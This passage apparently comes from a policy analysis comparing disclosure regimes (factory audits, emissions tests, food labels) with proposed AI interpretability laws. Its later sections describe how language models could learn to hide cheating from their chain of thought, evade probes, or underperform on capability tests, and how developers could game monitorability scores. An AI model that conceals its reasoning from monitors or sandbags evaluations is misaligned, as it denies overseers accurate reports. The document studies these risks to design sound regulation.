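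| Gujarat's usual audits | Auditors whom factories chose and paid | State regulator | Threshold | None | Power or water cut off | Invented readings | 7% of factories reported over the soot limit, 59% really over it |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Auditors assigned at random | State regulator | Threshold | 20% of readings repeated | Power or water cut off | Some invented readings | False passes fell 80%, and pollution fell |
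| Greenhouse-gas reports | Companies | Managers, investors | Scale | Some, through Europe's carbon market | None for high emissions | Emissions shifted to plants outside the rule | Falls of 7 to 8% |
| European fuel test | Laboratories that car makers paid | Regulators, tax offices, buyers | Limit on each company's average | No official one until 2021 | 95 euros per car for each gram over | Cars tuned to the test | About 65% of the official gain missing on the road |
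| On-board diagnostics | The car's computer | Drivers, inspectors | Threshold | Planted faults before approval | Failed inspections, large settlements | Erased codes, simulators, disabled checks | Cheap inspections, but Volkswagen's cheating went unnoticed |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Lenders | Applicants | Stock phrases | No routine one | Depends on the regulator | Vague phrases | Unknown |
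| New York's hiring audits | Auditors whom employers pay | Job candidates | Scale with no minimum | Little | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Silence, narrow readings of the law | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit |
| Frontier AI laws | Developers | Regulators, press, researchers | Mostly prose | Few before 2028 | Up to $1 million in California, $3 million in New York | Vague promises | Too early to tell |

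### What went with success

The best results came from Chile's labels, Gujarat's reformed audits and the greenhouse-gas reports. Companies in these regimes reported a physical quantity that an outsider could measure, and many of them could improve it without great expense. They also had something to lose from a bad number, though for greenhouse gases this was mostly their standing among competitors and investors.

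Whether anyone could catch a false measurement seems to matter more than who takes it. Chilean food companies measure the sugar in their own products and seem to have reported it honestly, perhaps because outsiders can check it. New York's restaurant inspectors were public employees with no stake in the restaurants, yet they gave a suspicious number of 13s, the worst score that still earns an A.

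Disclosure rules that let companies answer in prose worked badly. Risk warnings, reasons for refusing credit and AI safety frameworks all came to rely on phrases that could apply to almost any company. The threat of a lawsuit did not prevent this and probably made it worse. Rules that set thresholds are harder to judge. Food companies in Chile and the United States both cut the regulated substances to just under the threshold, but only the American labels hid the amount that remained.

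A dozen regimes are too few to separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Outsiders can check the physical quantities in these cases but not the others, so the cases can't show how well a good check would work on something as hard to define as faithfulness. Only Gujarat's reform was a randomised experiment, and it changed several things at once.

Earlier comparisons had the same weakness. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) covered eight American disclosure systems, and *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) covered eighteen policies, some of them international. In samples this small, one bad result can distort the conclusions. The 2004 paper presented the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a model of success, partly because of the fall in hospital admissions that a salmonella outbreak now explains better.

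The 2004 paper's distinction between having effects and being effective has lasted better. A disclosure rule has effects if it changes what people do, but it is effective only if those changes serve the rule's purpose. New York's restaurant grades clearly had effects, because diners changed where they spent their money, but nobody has shown that the grades were effective at preventing illness.

### When a cosmetic change pays

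A firm that falls short of a legal standard can improve the product or improve only the report. If it cares about nothing but cost, it will prefer the cosmetic change when

cost of cosmetic change + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of real change

The penalty includes fines, lost sales and any repairs that a regulator orders.

Suppose a developer's new model falls below a legal minimum for readable reasoning. For $2 million, the developer could train the model to write tidier reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers. Going back to a design that depends on written reasoning would cost $40 million in computing and lost sales. The cosmetic change is cheaper unless the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds $38 million. These numbers are invented:

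| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of the cosmetic change | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $2.1 million | Cosmetic |
| 90% | $1 million | $2.9 million | Cosmetic |
| 10% | $100 million | $12 million | Cosmetic |
| 50% | $100 million | $52 million | Real |
| 10% | $600 million | $62 million | Real |

California can impose a penalty of at most $1 million for one violation, and at that level better inspection makes almost no difference. With a penalty of $100 million, the regulator has to catch more than 38 percent of cosmetic changes. The EU's maximum penalty, 3 percent of turnover, would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, and a 7 percent chance of detection would then be enough.

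An order to fix the problem can matter more than the fine. If a regulator catches the developer and requires the $40 million change on top of a $1 million fine, being caught costs the developer $41 million. The cosmetic change then stops saving money once the chance of detection passes about 93 percent. Most of the money Volkswagen agreed to spend in its 2016 American settlement was for buying back or repairing cars.

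Governments can also make the real change cheaper, so the size of the monitorability tax matters. If research cut the cost of the real change from $40 million to $10 million, a 10 percent chance of an $80 million penalty would be enough to deter the cosmetic change. At the original cost, the penalty would have to be $380 million.

The rule leaves out the option of accepting a bad result. Most of Chile's cookie makers did this, keeping both the sugar and the warning label. A law that requires developers to publish a monitorability score but sets no minimum lets them do the same. They have less reason to fake a score if a low one is legal, but they also have no obligation to improve.

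It also assumes that someone at the firm makes a choice. When training teaches a model to stop mentioning its cheating, the cosmetic change may cost the developer nothing, and the developer may not know about it. A penalty can't deter a decision that nobody made, but it can give the developer a reason to look for the problem. If the law punishes only deception that the developer knew about, though, it gives the developer a reason not to look.

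### How much explainability a firm chooses

The chance of detection is not really a fixed number, because a firm can make its algorithm harder to inspect. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, built an economic model of that choice. A firm uses an algorithm that might harm the public, and a regulator sometimes audits it. The firm chooses *x*, how explainable the algorithm is, and *p*, the probability that it behaves properly, to minimise

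C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of complying, for example through internal audits, and explainability reduces it because the firm understands its own algorithm better. The rest is the expected fine, which is the probability of misconduct (1 − p) times the probability of an audit (m), the probability that the audit finds the misconduct (η) and the fine (F).

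Explainability therefore helps the firm police itself but may also help the regulator catch it. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 percent, the regulator audits half the time and the fine is $100 million. An audit of the opaque algorithm would detect misconduct that had occurred 30 percent of the time, so the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $3 million. A more explainable version would cost $1 million to build and save $4 million in internal checks.

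If audits of the explainable version succeed 40 percent of the time, the expected fine rises by $1 million and the firm comes out $2 million ahead. If they succeed 90 percent of the time, the expected fine rises by $6 million, and the firm loses $3 million by switching. It would rather stay opaque. It may even pay to make the algorithm harder to understand than it naturally is, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation. (The example holds the chance of misconduct fixed, whereas a firm in the full model would adjust that too.)

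Larger fines do not necessarily solve this. With a fine of $400 million, even the small improvement from 30 to 40 percent adds $4 million to the expected fine, and the firm loses $1 million by switching. The larger fine would also make the firm try harder to avoid misconduct, so the overall effect could go either way. The simple decision rule, in which a bigger penalty always favours the real change, leaves out the incentive that a larger fine gives the firm to hide misconduct.

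Telling the regulator how explainable each algorithm is can also backfire. The regulator might audit explainable algorithms less, because their owners probably comply, and firms would then want their algorithms to be explainable. Or it might audit them more, because those audits are the most likely to find something. Lambin and Raizonville call this second response "regulatory opportunism", and when it dominates, firms choose less explainability than they would if the regulator couldn't see it. They suggest that the regulator commit in advance not to single out the firms that are easiest to audit. They also suggest a minimum standard, although somebody would first have to define and measure explainability. They expect that making firms prove their innocence would strongly encourage explainability, but they did not model this.

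The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), keeps the central warning in its abstract that audits may stimulate the spread of black boxes. The paper offers theory without data, and it does not explain why any particular model became harder to read. There is no evidence, for example, that OpenAI made Astra harder to read to avoid inspection. But any law that fined developers for what their models' reasoning revealed would give them an incentive to make that reasoning harder to read.

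The theory also leaves out the main worry about interpretability interfaces, which is that a firm could fake explainability. It assumes that the regulator either sees nothing before the audit or sees the true level of explainability. In practice, a developer might earn lighter supervision with a readout that only seems to explain the model. A good score should therefore not lead to fewer audits until someone outside the company has confirmed it.

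### How far AI resembles the older cases

An AI model is easier to retest than anything else in the comparison. A regulator with a copy of the model can rerun a readout on the same input, delete part of the reasoning or plant a fault, and repeat this thousands of times, whereas a factory inspector cannot remeasure last month's smoke. Rerunning a readout shows whether the developer reported it correctly, but a correctly reported readout can still be unfaithful to the model's computation.

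There are also only a few frontier developers. New York City could not tell which of its many employers were breaking the hiring law, but a regulator could examine every frontier model. However, bunching would be hard to detect among so few developers, because it shows up only in large samples. A cluster of hundreds of yogurts is clearly not chance, but if five developers submit models and three score just above the minimum, that could easily be luck.

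AI is harder to regulate through disclosure because it changes so quickly. Chile announced its final sugar limit three years in advance, and the limit still meant the same thing when it took effect. Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol could, so a limit based on Sol would have been out of date almost immediately. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) found in *Targeting Transparency* that disclosure systems become less effective unless someone keeps updating them, and that they are more likely to last when some companies gain a competitive advantage from them. A developer whose models are unusually easy to interpret might therefore be the best defender of an interpretability rule.

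The harms that people fear most from AI are also rare. Every yogurt contains some sugar, but a dangerous deception might occur once in a hundred thousand tasks. If an auditor checks 3,000 random tasks and finds no deception, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the auditor would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. But a model that performs a million tasks a day could still deceive people hundreds of times a day.

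Medical errors may be a better comparison than food. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and reported that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It recommended public disclosure, but Fung and colleagues found that the states' disclosure systems had not worked. Telling an error from bad luck can take an expert investigation. Few people are present when an error happens, and even the doctor may not notice it. Most patients ignored the published figures and followed their own doctors' advice. An unfaithful readout is similarly hard to recognise, and the people it affects would seldom learn of it.

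Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients who would worsen their figures. Similarly, a developer could protect its monitorability score by keeping its hardest tasks away from the model that regulators test.

Disclosure can influence companies even when few ordinary people read it. Few people choose products based on a factory's toxic releases, yet some chemical companies started to cut pollution before the press or public had reacted to the figures, because managers expected trouble and wanted to avoid it. Business customers may also look at readouts when they choose an AI supplier. But if few people outside government would act on the readouts, most of the penalty has to come from the regulator.

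The largest difference is that the model itself may influence what the interface shows. People wrote Volkswagen's cheating software, but a language model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The older regimes are therefore a good guide to how developers will write documents, choose tests and interpret the scope of a law. They probably lead us to underestimate gaming that arises in the model, because everyone who cheated under them was a person whom fines could deter.

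### Is disclosure worth requiring?

The best-known sceptics, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), surveyed hundreds of requirements in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and argued that success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers must ask for the right facts, companies must supply them in good faith, and readers must understand and use them. Even willing organisations struggle. American police must tell suspects their rights, a simple message, yet two surveys collected 945 different versions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. One unit of a university hospital gave every patient the same consent statement, whatever the procedure.

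Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. They object to giving inexperienced people standard information and expecting them to make better decisions. That objection fits credit notices very well but has little bearing on a trained regulator reading a chain of thought. In 2010 they also accepted that disclosure could sometimes work, and gave the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an exception. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) took a harder line, stating that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer replied that the two professors had overreached by ignoring the many cases where disclosure does seem to work. Chile's labels and Britain's carbon reports support the reviewer.

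A more hopeful argument is that disclosure can be partial. A lender can publish how often its model wrongly refuses good applicants and wrongly accepts bad ones, broken down by group, without revealing how to trick or copy the model. Those error rates are also an easy first test of the lender. If one group bears most of the errors, or the lender can't say how many it makes, a regulator can demand the data, the code or the model itself. The details can go to an auditor, an agency or a court that must keep them confidential. A company that refuses all disclosure on the grounds that people would game the system may only be protecting itself.

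This approach suits interpretability interfaces. A developer could publish what share of planted deceptions its monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms, while only the regulator sees the transcripts and the monitor. This works well against gaming by applicants and copying by competitors, but less well against gaming by the developer, who may produce the published error rates. Every auditor or agency that sees the details also has its own interests, as the auditors of Gujarat's factories did.

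Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* whether governments could carry out such rules. They argue that a disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. Interpretability is hard to verify because researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Governments also lack the staff. Fewer than 1 percent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2022 went into public service.

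The US government's record supports their doubts. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies that were shown to use AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-scanning system. These agencies had no profits to protect and still could not agree on what counted as AI, so companies would have plenty of room to argue over what counts as an interpretability interface.

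Guha and colleagues also warn that requiring a certain level of interpretability might push developers towards less accurate models, though Rudin disputes that this trade-off exists for tabular data. Explaining every prediction could be too expensive for a system that makes millions a day. Extra paperwork for each release could delay updates that fix known faults, and large companies would cope with it better than small ones.

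They prefer disclosures about how well a system performs to disclosures about how the developer built it, because researchers still can't say how most design choices affect behaviour. Interpretability needs an exception for disclosures about whether training rewarded or punished what a model wrote in its chain of thought, because a good performance score could hide the damage from such training.

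Their doubts apply most strongly to a law that sets a minimum faithfulness score. Weil and colleagues, who generally favour disclosure, likewise advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed measure exists or the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. A law that required developers to keep the raw chain of thought and show it to a regulator would be easier to enforce, since anyone with access can see whether the text exists.

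### Predictions

The percentages below are judgements based on a small and mixed set of precedents. They apply if the United States or Europe has a binding law and companies have had two or three years to respond.

If a law requires companies to give reasons for individual decisions but nobody tests those reasons, most companies will send short stock phrases that are true but of little use (90 percent confidence). American lenders have done this for decades. The prediction would be wrong if most notices in a random sample told people how much a better record would have changed the result. A law can require that information, and a regulator with access to the model can check it by changing the applicant's data and running the model again.

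If companies can decide for themselves whether such a law covers them, most of those it was meant to cover will decide that it doesn't (80 percent). The law should define its scope by what the software does and require every company that claims an exemption to sign a statement explaining why. Inspectors could then test the prediction by checking a random sample of those statements. The prediction fails if nearly all the claims were justified.

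**A preserved chain of thought.** If a law sets a minimum monitorability score and developers run a published test themselves, scores will rise faster on that test than on new questions that only the regulator has (85 percent likely). Equal gains on both would count against this prediction. The regulator should keep some questions secret, change them often and sample the deployed model on dates the developer doesn't know.

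If the law instead bans particular designs, such as looping, new models will still do increasing amounts of reasoning without writing it down (80 percent). Most of the increase would come from ordinary progress in pretraining, not cheating. The prediction fails if the problems models can solve without written working get no harder over two generations under such a ban. A limit on that ability would be harder to get around than a list of banned designs. But a developer could train its model to do badly on tests of the ability, so the regulator would have to try hard to draw it out.

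If regulators fined developers for misconduct that appears in the chain of thought, training would put more pressure on that text, deliberately or not, and models would mention less of their cheating (65 percent). Lambin and Raizonville's model describes this incentive, and the experiments on training pressure show how it could have this effect. It would count against the prediction if training records showed no new pressure and models that took planted opportunities to cheat admitted it as often as before. A law could require developers to record any grading of the chain of thought, and reduce the penalty for misconduct that they find there and report themselves.

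If a regulator demanded **readouts of internal states** today, developers would supply long lists of named features, or probe scores on familiar examples, of little practical use to the regulator (80 percent likely). They might do this in good faith, since the tools are still limited. The prediction fails if inspectors with the readouts find clearly more planted faults than inspectors with only the chain of thought. Approval should depend on that comparison, not on how much material the developer supplies, much as regulators approve on-board diagnostics by checking that they detect broken parts.

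If developers also train their models to trigger a probe less often, some models will learn to evade the probe and keep misbehaving (60 percent). Confidence is lower here because the evidence comes from chains of thought rather than probes. Someone independent could test the prediction by training a new probe on the finished model. If the new probe found no more deception than the old one, that would count against the prediction. The regulator or an outside evaluator should hold at least one probe that is never used in training.

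A mandate for concept layers or other readable designs would mostly lead to real changes in credit scoring and similar decisions from tabular data (65 percent likely), because simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones there. This prediction would be wrong if most lenders reported searching for an accurate readable model and finding none. An outside team with the same data should repeat a sample of those searches.

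Frontier developers have far more to lose. Under a similar mandate, they would offer a readable model for regulated uses and keep their most capable models outside the rule (80 percent likely). This prediction would be weakened if, within three years, any leading developer built its most capable model around a concept layer, including for internal work. To keep developers from splitting their models this way, the law would have to cover internal models and affiliated companies. Inspectors would also need to check the concept layer for leakage by rounding its scores.
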